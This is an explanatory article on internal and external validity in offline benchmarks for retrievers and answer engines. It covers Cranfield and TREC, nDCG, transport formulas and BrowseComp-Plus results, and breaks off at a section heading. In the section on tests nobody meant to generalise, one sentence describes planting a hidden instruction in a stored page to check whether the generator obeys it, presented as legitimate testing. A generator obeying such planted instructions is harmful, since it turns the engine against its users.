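# Internal and external validity in offline benchmarks for search and answer systems

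## Internal validity, external validity and offline tests of search systems

An offline benchmark tests a search or answer system on stored documents and questions, with a fixed scoring rule and no live users. Researchers in information retrieval, the branch of computer science that studies search, have built such tests since the 1950s, and most published comparisons of search methods rely on them. Anyone can repeat the test, and a difference in scores usually has one identifiable cause. However, the test leaves out much of what happens when people use a search system.

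Suppose a team has built a new retriever, the part of a search system that picks candidate documents out of a large store. The team can test it overnight on a stored collection or for a month with live users. In the overnight test, the old and new retrievers get the same few hundred questions over the same documents, with everything else held fixed. The team learns which retriever found more of the documents that human assessors had marked as relevant, and can compare their results on any question, but it doesn't learn whether users would notice the difference.

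For the month-long test, the team would send a random half of its visitors to the new version and compare their behavior with that of the other half. If visitors with the new retriever rephrase their questions less often, by more than chance would explain, the retriever is very probably the reason. But that finding is about one site's visitors in one month. If the two halves behave alike, the team can't easily tell whether the retriever found nothing better or a later part of the system lost the gain.

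### Internal, external and construct validity

The terms for comparing these two tests come from psychology and education research. The psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity in 1957, and *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (Campbell and Stanley, 1963) restated the distinction for people who study teaching. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference "in this specific experimental instance". External validity concerns how far the effect extends to other populations, settings, versions of the treatment and ways of measuring the outcome. Campbell and Stanley regarded internal validity as the minimum, since nobody can interpret an experiment without it, and they thought the two were often at odds.

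Campbell and Stanley also listed rival explanations that can undermine a causal claim, some of which are easy to picture in search. One is "history", the events that fall between two measurements. If the team switched every visitor to the new retriever on a Monday and compared that week with the one before, an election could explain the change in behaviour. Another is "instrumentation", a change in the measuring device or the scorers, such as a stricter group of assessors grading the new retriever's documents.

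The overnight test rules out both because the same stored question can go through each retriever. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in a textbook on experiments, define an effect as the difference between what happened under a treatment and what would have happened without it. A researcher can't observe both outcomes for the same patient, who either takes the drug or doesn't, but can observe both for the same question. This is the main source of an offline test's internal validity, which is how well the test supports the claim that, within that study, the thing varied caused the difference observed.

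Campbell later proposed calling internal validity "local molar causal validity". The label is clumsy, as Shadish and colleagues concede in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, but useful. "Local" limits the conclusion to the materials and conditions of the study. "Molar" means that an experiment tests a whole package. For example, a new retriever may come with a new index and a new way of splitting pages into passages. A clean comparison then shows that the package helped, but not which part did.

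In 1979 Campbell and Thomas Cook expanded internal and external validity to four types. One addition, statistical conclusion validity, concerns whether treatment and outcome vary together beyond chance. *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (Sturm and Flexer, 2023) illustrates this with software that sorts 698 ballroom recordings by dance style. On one random split of the data into training and test sets, one family of classifiers scored higher on most measures. Over 1,000 random splits, the best classifier in that family beat the best of the competing classifiers only about three times in five.

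The other addition was construct validity, which for a benchmark means how well a score measures the quality it is named after. In Shadish and colleagues' example, a psychotherapist uses a patient's answers to a 21-item depression questionnaire to judge whether the patient is depressed, and rarely cares about the answers themselves. In search, an assessor's mark of "relevant" is often used as a measure of usefulness. The computer scientist Ellen Voorhees notes in her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that laboratory tests reduce relevance to similarity of topic. A page can be on topic but useless to someone who has already read it. *Leveraging LLMs to Evaluate Usefulness of Document* (2025) therefore treats usefulness as a separate quality to grade.

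External validity is how far a finding holds for other systems, questions, users, settings and times. Shadish and colleagues describe the threats to it as interactions, in which the effect depends on something the study held constant. For example, a retriever might help with long questions but hurt with two-word ones, or help one answer-writing model and make no difference to another. They also point out that few causal relationships in social life would count as holding if the effect had to be the same size everywhere. A team that expects its offline gain to carry over should therefore say whether it means the size of the gain or only its direction.

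Retrieval researchers often use these terms more loosely. Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues (2023), in *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform*, call a study internally valid if the data support its conclusions, and externally valid if repeating it on different but similar data gives similar observations. By that definition, a result that recurs on a dozen stored collections has external validity even if no one has ever used the system, whereas the broader definition takes users into account.

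Reproducibility, which means that the same test gives the same result when run again, is separate from all of these. Sturm and Flexer describe a music "genre recognition" system that relied on sounds too low for people to hear, apparently left in the recordings by the way someone had collected them. Such a system could score identically on every run without recognising genre. Conversely, nobody can rerun the team's live experiment exactly, because the same month of traffic won't recur, but random assignment can still support a sound causal conclusion about that month. The distinction between laboratory and field is also different from the one between internal and external validity. A field experiment can provide strong evidence about cause, and it is reasonable to ask whether its finding would hold in the laboratory.

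### The test collection, from Cranfield to TREC

A test collection is the stored material for an offline search test. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) lists its classic parts: documents, each with an identifier; topics, which are questions or statements of need; and relevance judgments, which record which documents are relevant to which topic. The researcher loads the documents into the search system, submits the topics one by one and saves the lists that come back, which together are called a "run". A metric is then used to calculate a number from the run and the judgments.

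The earliest test collections were used to compare library catalogues. In the 1950s librarians argued over rival cataloguing schemes, and one of them, Thorne, wanted a "yardstick" to settle the arguments. In an early trial, two groups searched 15,000 catalogue entries for the same 98 requests. Each group decided for itself what counted as relevant, and their decisions were quite different. Cyril Cleverdon, who ran the tests at Cranfield in England that gave the method its name, concluded that one central process should produce the relevance judgments.

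Cleverdon's first large collection, Cranfield I, had 18,000 papers and 1,200 questions, each written to retrieve one particular paper. A search succeeded if it returned that paper. For Cranfield II, he built a smaller collection and had relevance judged more carefully. Researchers who had written around 200 recent papers supplied questions summing up the problems they had worked on, and graded their own references from 1 to 5 for relevance. Students then checked every document against every question and asked the researchers about anything the researchers had missed. The finished collection had 1,400 documents (titles, authors and abstracts), 221 or 225 questions depending on the count, and a relevance judgment for every pairing of document and question.

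As collections grew, assessors could no longer judge every document for every topic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) since the early 1990s. Organisers hand out documents and topics, research groups send back runs, and assessors judge only a pool of documents drawn from those runs. *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning* (2026) describes depth-k pooling, in which the pool for each topic consists of the top k documents from every participating system. With 20 systems and k set to 100, assessors read at most 2,000 documents per topic.

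Later users of the collection usually count every unjudged document as not relevant. Fröbe and colleagues consider this reasonable where many different systems contributed to a deep pool, and doubtful where a topic is broad or has very many relevant documents. It is a concern for the team with the new retriever, because a relevant document that no earlier system found would add nothing to the retriever's score.

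The judges have also changed. Ideally the people who supplied the topics also judge the documents, as at Cranfield, but Hagen, Potthast and Stein (2023) note in *Evaluation* that in practice third parties do it. Test collections still give researchers experimental control. Voorhees (2002) argues in *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* that they let researchers isolate the effects of different system parameters, with more statistical power and at lower cost than user studies.

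### Recall at k and nDCG

Recall at k is the share of all the relevant documents for a question that appear in the first k results:

$$\text{recall@}k = \frac{\text{relevant documents in the top } k}{\text{all relevant documents for the question}}$$

It ignores order within the top k. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, takes order into account and also allows degrees of relevance. Each document contributes its relevance grade divided by a discount that grows with its rank, and the sum is the DCG:

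$$\text{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\text{grade}_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1.

Say assessors graded documents from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (excellent), and the retriever returned these five:

| Rank | Document | Grade | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 3 | C | 3 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
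| 4 | D | 0 | 2.32 | 0.00 |
| 5 | E | 1 | 2.58 | 0.39 |

The retriever missed one relevant document in the collection, F, which has grade 2. If any grade above 0 counts as relevant, the collection has four relevant documents. Recall at 3 is therefore 2/4, or 0.50, and recall at 5 is 3/4, or 0.75. The DCG is 3.89. The best possible ranking is C, A, F, E, with a DCG of 3.00 + 1.26 + 1.00 + 0.43 = 5.69, so nDCG at 5 is 3.89/5.69, or 0.68.

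Putting the same five documents in their best order (C, A, E, then the two irrelevant ones) leaves recall at 5 at 0.75 but raises nDCG to 0.84. It can't go higher, because reordering doesn't bring in F. Some researchers replace the grade in the formula with 2^grade − 1, which gives excellent documents extra weight. With that version, the original ranking scores 0.64 instead of 0.68, so nDCG figures are comparable only when they use the same formula. A benchmark usually reports the average over all its questions.

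The logarithmic discount is in effect a guess about how quickly people's attention fades as they read down a list. Balog and Zhai (2024) argue more generally in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* that scoring against a test collection is already a simple simulation of a user, usually without anyone specifying which user.

### An answer engine, stage by stage

An answer engine searches documents and replies in writing, usually with citations. Suppose someone types "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?" A language model may answer from what it learned in training, or it may write one or more search queries. (A search agent searches many times, reading the results before it writes the next query.) The retriever then makes a fast, rough selection of perhaps several hundred candidate documents. A slower, more precise reranker reorders them and passes a handful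 to the generator, also a language model, which uses them to write the reply. The person reads it and may then open a citation, ask a follow-up question about reheating, or act on the answer.

Benchmarks differ in how many of these stages they cover. The usual simplifications are these:

| Stage | What an offline benchmark usually fixes | What it usually removes |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | The question's wording; often a rule that the system always searches | Questions the system would have answered unaided; earlier conversation |
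| Retrieval | The documents and the relevance judgments | New, edited and deleted pages; publishers competing for position; the user's location and history |
| Reranking | The list of candidates, identical for every reranker | Changes in the candidates when the retriever changes; often the cost of delay |
| Generation | The model version, the instructions and the number of passages; the reference answer or grader | Model updates; the layout of the real product |
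| User's response | A scoring rule in the user's place | Clicks, follow-up questions, trust, and what the person does next |

The grader in the fourth row is increasingly an LLM judge, a language model that marks answers in place of a person. The last row is the most drastic. Balog and Zhai point out that the standard set-up assumes a user who always gets a ranked list and can always recognise a relevant document in it. An answer engine shows its reader a few paragraphs and some links instead of that list.

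In use, the stages also depend on one another. If the model decides not to search, the quality of the retriever has no effect on that answer. A poor answer changes the person's next question, and therefore what the system retrieves for it. The team's overnight test covers only the second row and takes the other four as given.

### Field evaluation and A/B tests

Field evaluation is any measurement of a deployed system with real users or through its real interface. Examples include a company studying its own logs and a researcher sending questions to a public answer engine and recording which sites it cites. An A/B test is a field experiment in which the operator randomly assigns users to two versions of the system and compares outcomes. Random assignment justifies a causal conclusion because it makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded. *Continuous Online Evaluation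 of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) describes A/B testing as a standard way to compare retrieval systems by how users interact with them.

Balog and Zhai count online evaluation as the most direct measure of quality, but list several drawbacks. The operator has little control over who the users are or what they want, which makes results harder to interpret. A weak new version may put people off the product. A system that isn't ready for real users can't be tested online, and a new retriever can't be added to an experiment that has ended, though it can be run on an old test collection in an evening. Construct validity is also a problem, because a reader who clicks no citation may be satisfied with the answer or may have stopped believing it, and both produce the same log entry.

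## Why controlling a test can narrow what it shows

A controlled test measures the effect of a change under conditions the researcher sets. The result may not hold in real use if the change affects a stage that the test held fixed, or if users ask a different mix of questions. Simple arithmetic shows how each problem arises and how far careful analysis can correct for it.

### A gain at one stage, a loss at another

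Suppose the owner of a web page about food storage rewrites it so that an answer engine will cite it more often. The engine can cite the page only if it decides to search, and if the page then gets through retrieval and reranking to the generator. The chance of a citation is therefore a product of three probabilities:

$$P(\text{cited}) = P(\text{search runs}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{search runs}) \times P(\text{cited} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

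The vertical bar means "given that", and "retrieved" here means that the page reached the generator. The identity is exact unless the engine cites a page it hasn't retrieved, for example because the model produced the link from memory.

In this invented example the owner follows 200 questions, and search always runs:

| | Before the rewrite | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Search runs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
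| Retrieved, given search | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Cited, given retrieved | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Cited overall | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| Citations over 200 questions | 40 | 35 |

An offline benchmark that always gives the generator the page measures only the third row, where the rewrite produces a relative gain of 25%. This is a conditional effect, meaning the effect of a change at one stage with earlier stages held fixed. The total effect, across the whole system, is a loss of one citation in eight. Both figures are correct, but they have different estimands. An estimand is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate, including the system and population it applies to.

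Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, reviewed 45 studies and concluded that rewriting a page to win citations can make an engine less likely to retrieve it. This is plausible because extra quotations and figures may give the generator more to use while diluting the words that match the question.

The owner in the example breaks even if the chance of retrieval falls to 0.40, since 0.40 × 0.50 equals the original 0.20. The chance that the engine searches at all doesn't affect this calculation, because one page's wording won't normally change it. If the engine searched for only 60% of questions, the overall rate would fall from 0.12 to 0.105, which is the same relative loss on fewer citations. Martinez recommends reporting the chance of retrieval and the chance of citation separately, and accepts a combined score only if its weights match a stated objective.

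For the multiplication to be valid, the 0.50 in the table has to be the citation rate on the questions for which the engine still retrieves the rewritten page. A benchmark that always gives the generator the page measures the rate on all its questions, including those for which the engine would no longer retrieve the page.

Suppose the benchmark uses the 100 questions for which the engine retrieved the original page, and the generator cites the rewritten page on 50 of them. In use, the engine fails to retrieve the rewritten page for 30 of the 100. If those 30 are typical, 15 citations are lost and 35 remain, as in the table. But the page may have been a poor match for those questions anyway, and perhaps only five would have produced a citation. Then 45 citations remain, the overall rate is 0.225, and the rewrite has helped. The benchmark result and the loss of retrieval are the same in both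 cases, so telling them apart requires running the rewritten page through the whole system.

The benchmark also usually keeps the competing pages unchanged. Martinez points out that when a metric divides an answer among its sources, one source's share can grow only if another's shrinks. If an answer draws on five pages and all five owners make the same rewrite, they can't all increase their share, however much one owner gained by making it alone.

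Later stages can also cancel out an improvement in retrieval. The team with the new retriever might raise recall at 100 from 0.70 to 0.80 and see no change in the answers, because the reranker passes on only five documents and picks the same five as before.

### A different mix of questions

Even when a change disturbs nothing else, its average effect depends on the cases in the average. The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work through a medical version of this. Researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment for each age group. They then want the effect in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, they can take the Los Angeles result for each age group and weight it by New York's ages:

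$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. The asterisk marks the target population, and do(x) means that an experimenter sets x rather than observing it. Pearl and Bareinboim call this a transport formula. It combines experimental results from one place with descriptive data from another.

For a comparison of two search systems, the formula reduces to an average of the effects within each type of question, weighted by that type's share of the questions in use. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the new retriever raises the share of correct answers by 10 percentage points on factual questions and lowers it by 5 on all others.

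| Mix of questions | Factual | Other | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark, 80% factual | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.2 × (−5) = −1 | +7 points |
| Site, 30% factual | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.7 × (−5) = −3.5 | −0.5 points |

The team would see results improve clearly on the benchmark and get slightly worse on the site, although the retriever behaves identically in both. The gains and losses cancel out when one question in three is factual. If the retriever had helped with both types of question, no mix could have turned the gain into a loss, so a benchmark is much more useful to outsiders if it reports results by type instead of only the average.

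Reweighting costs precision. If the benchmark has 160 factual questions and 40 others, then after reweighting those 40 questions carry 70% of the result. Assuming that scores vary about equally within each type, the reweighted estimate is only as precise as one from 78 questions drawn in the right proportions. A team that expects to reweight should therefore collect plenty of every type that might matter, including types that are rare in the benchmark's source. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, recommend something similar for experiments with people: where random sampling isn't feasible, researchers should deliberately include people and settings that differ in ways likely to affect the result. (Reweighting logged data from a live system uses related arithmetic.)

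#### When the formula holds

According to Pearl and Bareinboim, the formula is valid if the researcher has observed a set of pre-treatment characteristics that is "S-admissible". This means that once the treatment and the characteristics are known, no remaining difference between the two populations affects the outcome. In the retriever example, the new retriever must have the same effect on factual questions on the site as on factual questions in the benchmark.

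It is a strong assumption that a retriever's gain on a benchmark's factual questions will carry over to a site's factual questions, because the label "factual" may cover different kinds of questions. The benchmark's might be about the capitals of countries, while the site's are about yesterday's prices. The retriever could gain 10 points on the first kind and nothing on the second. Weighting the results by the share of factual questions wouldn't fix this, because the difference is within the category.

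A related problem arises when researchers have measured only a proxy for what matters. In Pearl and Bareinboim's second example, age affects how people respond to treatment, but the researchers have recorded language proficiency, which is correlated with age. Proficiency differs between Los Angeles and New York. If New Yorkers are the same age as Angelenos but pick up language skills earlier, the original result applies unchanged, and reweighting it by proficiency would make it wrong. If New Yorkers are older, the original result may well be wrong. The researchers can't tell from the proficiency data which is true, so they need to know why the cities differ as well as by how much.

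Many variables in search data, such as device type, stand in for what users want. Suppose a site gets a larger share of its questions from phones than the benchmark did. If that is because more people want quick local answers, the team should expect a different effect from the one the benchmark measured. But if the company has promoted its app and the same people are asking the same questions on another device, reweighting the results by device would make a correct estimate wrong.

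If the benchmark left out a type of question, the team has no measured effect to weight, but it can still calculate how large a loss on those questions would cancel the gain on the rest. Suppose the benchmark covers 80% of the site's questions, with an average gain of 7 points after reweighting, and the other 20% are follow-up questions that depend on an earlier answer. The covered questions contribute 5.6 points to the overall effect, so the new retriever would have to lose 28 points on follow-ups to cancel the gain, which seems unlikely. If half of the site's questions were follow-ups, a loss of 7 points would be enough, and the team would have little reason to be confident of an overall gain.

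The formula also fails when the treatment itself changes z. People who find that an engine copes well with hard questions may start asking more of them, so last month's mix would give the wrong weights. Pearl and Bareinboim give the weighting for such cases:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P^*(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z \mid do(x))$$

The last term is now the distribution of z after the treatment has affected it. The formula also applies to the rewritten page about food storage, where x is the rewrite, y is a citation, and z is whether the engine retrieves the page. An unretrieved page gets no citations, so the sum reduces to the chance of citation given retrieval times the chance of retrieval after the rewrite. A benchmark with a fixed set of retrieved pages can't measure the chance of retrieval after the rewrite.

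Bareinboim and Pearl's *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) extends the theory with a procedure that starts from a causal diagram, on which the researcher marks every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. The procedure returns a transport formula whenever the diagram permits one, and the paper shows that transport is possible if and only if a particular structure is absent from the diagram. Drawing the diagram is the difficult part for a search team, because marking every mechanism as possibly different leaves nothing to carry over from the experiment, while leaving off a mark without good reason produces a formula the team shouldn't trust.

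Still, the exercise forces the team to state its assumptions. Pearl and Bareinboim complain that work on external validity mostly lists things that might go wrong, since researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A warning that "results may not generalise to other queries" is hard to dispute or use, but someone can test the claim "we expect the same gain on factual questions from any site".

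### Whether control has to cost generality

Both of these problems come from holding something constant, but that doesn't show that every gain in internal validity reduces external validity. Campbell and Stanley said only that the two were frequently at odds, and they called designs strong in both "obviously our ideal". Later writers were more categorical. The philosopher Francesco Guala wrote of experiments in economics, "The more artificial the environment, the better for internal validity", and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright called the tradeoff a "well-known methodological truism".

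Many researchers believe that internal validity has to come first. The sociologist Shane Thye argued that if a relationship may be spurious, it doesn't matter whether it holds in other settings. On this view, a team that can't tell whether its retriever caused an improvement has no finding to apply at another site.

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller (2010), in *Why a Trade-Off?*, argue that the belief in a tradeoff between internal and external validity is hard to reconcile with the belief that external validity requires internal validity. If an experiment without internal validity has no external validity either, a researcher can't give up internal validity to gain external validity. Increasing internal validity shouldn't reduce external validity either, since external validity depends on it.

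This argument works best if validity is all or nothing. If it comes in degrees, a team could accept a little more doubt about the cause to test a much wider range of questions, and both beliefs could be true. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller themselves say it is unsettled whether an experiment can be more or less internally valid.

Their argument that artificiality is not the cause is more persuasive. They consider several things that critics might mean by the word. If people behave differently because they know they are being watched, that distorts the experiment's own result as well as any wider conclusion. If handing over tokens in a game is a poor measure of trust, the problem is construct validity. Some field experiments are also stranger than laboratory ones. They imagine an experimenter introducing money to a remote community that has never used it, and compare this with a laboratory where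 people do familiar sums for a reward.

Jiménez-Buedo and Miller's discussion of anonymity is the most useful part of their work for search. Economists often keep the players in an experimental game anonymous, whereas people outside the laboratory usually know whom they are dealing with. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller point out that experimenters can also keep acquaintance from confusing the result by matching players on how well they know each other, or by assigning them at random regardless of acquaintance. Making everyone anonymous is easier when there are few subjects. Any narrowing of the result would come from testing only one level of a variable that might matter.

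A researcher comparing rerankers can test them on candidate lists from one retriever or from five different retrievers. Either way, all the rerankers get the same candidates, so any difference in scores can be clearly attributed to the rerankers. Using five retrievers also shows whether the best reranker stays best when the retriever changes. This adds some external validity without reducing internal validity, but it takes more computing time.

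Jiménez-Buedo and Miller support their argument with a field experiment that the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran at ten day-care centres in Haifa over 20 weeks. In the fifth week, six of the centres began to fine parents who arrived ten or more minutes late, while the other four changed nothing. Lateness rose at those six centres and stayed high after they dropped the fine in week 17. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had come to treat lateness as something they could buy.

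Gneezy and Rustichini's experiment with fining parents for lateness took place in ordinary life, but they were cautious about generalising the result, which might depend on details such as the size of the fine. Repeating the experiment in other cities and with other kinds of lateness would show how widely the result holds. It would also help to rule out rival explanations, such as resentment among parents who had heard that other centres weren't charging. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller conclude that if one remedy improves both internal and external validity, the two can't be generally opposed.

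That shows that the tradeoff isn't logically necessary, but it doesn't help a researcher who can afford only one experiment. Shadish and colleagues write that "in a world of limited resources" researchers always make tradeoffs among types of validity. Money spent on a larger sample can't be spent on keeping participants from dropping out. The organisations willing to let a researcher assign people at random may also be unusual. Jiménez-Buedo and Miller dismiss such reasons as merely pragmatic, but benchmark builders have to deal with them. With money for 10,000 relevance judgments, organisers can have 100 documents judged for each of 100 questions, or 20 documents for each of 500. Judging more documents per question makes the comparison fairer to a retriever that finds unusual documents, while a larger set of questions can cover more types.

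Researchers also disagree about whether to spend a limited budget on internal or external validity. The psychologist Lee Cronbach, whose objections Shadish and colleagues discuss, called internal validity "trivial, past-tense, and local" and preferred timely, representative studies even if they were less rigorous. Campbell and Robert Boruch had argued the opposite in 1975, on the grounds that too many rival explanations survive outside experiments. Shadish and colleagues think the balance should depend on what a field already knows. They cite cancer research, where early studies accept many false positives to avoid missing a promising treatment, later ones establish whether the treatment works under ideal conditions, and the last ones test it in actual use. A search team could reasonably do the same, accepting a narrow benchmark for choosing among fifty retrievers but not for deciding whether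 to launch one.

### Tests that nobody meant to generalise

Some experiments don't need to resemble ordinary life. The psychologist Douglas Mook made this case in 1983 against critics who faulted laboratory studies for artificial settings and unrepresentative samples. He argued that researchers often aren't predicting what will happen outside the laboratory. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen inside it, or showing that something can happen, even if it rarely does. The marketing researchers Calder, Phillips and Tybout argued in *Beyond External Validity* (1983) that external validity matters less than other kinds of validity when a study's purpose is to test a theory.

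Both of Mook's purposes have equivalents in search. To test the claim that generators use a fact equally well wherever it appears among the retrieved passages, a researcher can put the same five passages in every possible order and see whether the answers change. Users will never see most of those 120 orders, but if the answers change, the claim is wrong as a general claim. A researcher can also plant a hidden instruction in a stored page and see whether the generator obeys it. One clear success shows that the attack is possible, and an engineer may want to fix the weakness before anyone knows how common such pages are.

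Mook adds that an artificial setting sometimes strengthens a generalisation. If a retriever finds the right page from two misspelt words, without the user's location or search history, it will probably also handle an easier version of the query.

This defence depends on what the researchers then claim. If they rank ten retrievers on a benchmark and advise readers to adopt the winner, they are predicting how it will perform elsewhere. They need evidence for that prediction, even if their comparison was sound.

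### What an offline test adds to an A/B test

A properly randomised A/B test also has internal validity, although talk of a tradeoff can suggest that only offline tests do. It measures the total effect on real visitors. Shadish and colleagues regard random assignment as the best way to secure internal validity because it leaves the researcher with few assumptions to defend.

An offline test can also compare many systems without needing large numbers of visitors. Suppose 20% of visitors rephrase their questions and the team wants a live test to detect a fall to 19%. By a common rule of thumb, that takes about 25,600 visitors for each version. If the team has a new retriever, a new reranker and a new generator, there are eight combinations of old and new, and a live test that can compare any two of them with that precision needs about 205,000 visitors in all. Offline, the team can run all eight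 on the same few hundred questions in an evening. If it keeps the documents and the software, it can repeat the test next year with a ninth combination.

Offline tests also make it easier to attribute a difference to one component. An A/B test gives a sound estimate for the whole package that the team randomised, but the team can't isolate one stage just by selecting the relevant part of the log. Suppose an experimenter could randomly show an engine the old or the new version of the rewritten page, and got the more favourable of the results described earlier, with 40 citations from 100 retrievals for the old version and 45 from 70 for the new one. Among retrieved pages, the citation rate would jump from 40% to 64%, but mostly because questions that the page matched poorly had dropped out. On the same 100 questions, the rate rose from 40% to 50%. Random assignment made the two sets of questions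 comparable, but selecting only the retrieved cases made them differ again. An offline test avoids this by giving the generator both versions for every question.

The advantages of an offline test depend on keeping the other conditions the same, which running it offline doesn't guarantee. A team might compare its new retriever's score with one published for the old retriever two years ago. If the passages are now shorter and a different LLM judge marks the answers, the team can't attribute the difference to the retriever, so the comparison has weak internal validity. If the test also used 50 questions about a single company's products, its external validity is weak too, because the team has little basis for a claim about other questions.

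Even when every system is tested under identical conditions, a researcher can misread what produced a high score. The music software that relied on inaudible sounds is one example. Sturm and Flexer also report that slight changes to the audio, irrelevant to the task, can make apparently excellent systems useless. A retriever could similarly score well by favoring long documents if the relevant documents in a collection were usually the longest ones. On a site where the best answers are short, favoring long documents would make its results worse.

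## Fixed document collections and swapping one component at a time

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI researchers published in April 2025 to test search agents. Each question has a short answer that is easy to check but very hard to find. In one, the agent must identify a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, has a backstory involving selfless ascetics, and had a television show with fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and 1980s. Many characters fit any one of these clues, so the agent has to combine the clues over a series of searches.

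Agents usually take this test on the live web, through a commercial search service. If one agent outscores another, the reason may be the language model, the search engine or the date of the run. Two teams can't give their agents the same pages because the web changes between runs, and some pages now contain the benchmark's answers. Researchers also can't calculate recall, because they have no list of the relevant pages.

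*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps as many of the BrowseComp questions as possible and replaces the web with a stored collection of 100,195 documents. Every agent searches the same documents, so a researcher can change the retriever while keeping the agent the same, or change the agent while keeping the retriever the same.

### Building the collection

BrowseComp supplies answers without sources, so Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer, and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. o3 returned nothing usable for 124 questions, and for another 137, at least one of the pages didn't exist or wouldn't download.

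Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours on the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and checked that the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If the documents fell short, the students searched the web themselves for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.

The collection also needed distractors, which are documents that look relevant but are wrong. To find them, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent these to Google, and downloaded up to 100 results for each. Many distractors therefore match one clue but not the others. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, including 2.9 "gold" documents that contain the answer, and about 76 distractors.

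This process removed 436 questions, just over a third, and the removals weren't random. Some questions had wrong official answers and 13 had ambiguous ones, so dropping them makes the scores more trustworthy. But the team also dropped 42 questions that required distances from Google Maps, along with questions whose pages were hard to download and questions for which neither o3 nor a student could document the answer. The remaining questions can be answered from static text that o3 or a student could find when they already knew the answer, so the benchmark no longer tests an agent's skill with maps and interactive pages. The collection may also slightly favor o3 when o3 is evaluated on it, since o3 chose many of the evidence pages, though Chen and colleagues don't test for this.

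### Swapping the retriever

In the main experiment, each search returned five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens (a few hundred words), and GPT-4.1 judged whether the agent's final answer matched the official one. Chen and colleagues ran each agent with BM25, a 1990s formula that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. They then replaced BM25 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that turns queries and documents into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's, so it can find relevant pages that don't use the query's words.

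| Agent | Accuracy with BM25 (%) | Accuracy with Qwen3-Embedding-8B (%) | Gain (points) | Ratio | Share of errors removed | Searches per question with BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90 | 70.12 | 14.22 | 1.25 | 32% | 23.2 |
| o3 | 49.28 | 63.49 | 14.21 | 1.29 | 28% | 25.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.34 | 36.75 | 22.41 | 2.56 | 26% | 10.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58 | 35.42 | 20.84 | 2.43 | 24% | 10.4 |
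| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04 | 28.67 | 9.63 | 1.51 | 12% | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49 | 10.36 | 6.87 | 2.97 | 7% | 0.9 |

In each row, the questions, documents, agent and instructions are the same, so the retriever and its index account for the gain. The better retriever clearly raises scores on these 830 questions. To cancel GPT-5's gain over all 1,266 BrowseComp questions, the better retriever would have to lower its score by 27 points on the 436 missing ones.

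The size of the effect is another matter. Which agent benefited most depends on the scale: Claude Sonnet 4 gained the most points, Qwen3-32B multiplied its score by the most, and GPT-5 got rid of the largest share of its errors. If the agent and the retriever simply added their contributions, every agent would gain the same number of points. The departure from that is the interaction:

$$[A(a, \text{Qwen}) - A(a, \text{BM25})] - [A(b, \text{Qwen}) - A(b, \text{BM25})]$$

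Here A is accuracy, and a and b are two agents. For GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interaction is 20.84 − 9.63 = 11.21 points.

Rescaling the scores cannot remove this interaction, because the agents' ranking reverses when the retriever changes. With BM25, Gemini 2.5 Pro beats GPT-4.1 by 4.46 points, but with the embedding retriever it loses by 6.75. Both gaps are more than twice their standard error if the two agents' results are treated as independent. A team that had tested agents only with BM25 would have picked the wrong one for a product with a better retriever, even though nothing was wrong with its experiment.

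Part of the explanation is that agents rewrite their queries. When Chen and colleagues submitted the complete question as a single query, BM25 returned 1.2% of the evidence documents in its first five results and Qwen3-Embedding-8B returned 14.5%. GPT-5 made up for much of BM25's weakness by searching more than 20 times per question. Over a whole run, it found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 and 79.0% with the embedding retriever.

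The number of searches doesn't fully explain how much a model gains from a better retriever. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B has three settings for how much reasoning it does. At the lowest, it searched about twice per question and gained 15.4 points from the better retriever. At the highest, it searched nearly 20 times and gained 14.2 points. More searching raised its accuracy a great deal but hardly changed the gain from the better retriever.

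### Supplying the evidence or the whole document

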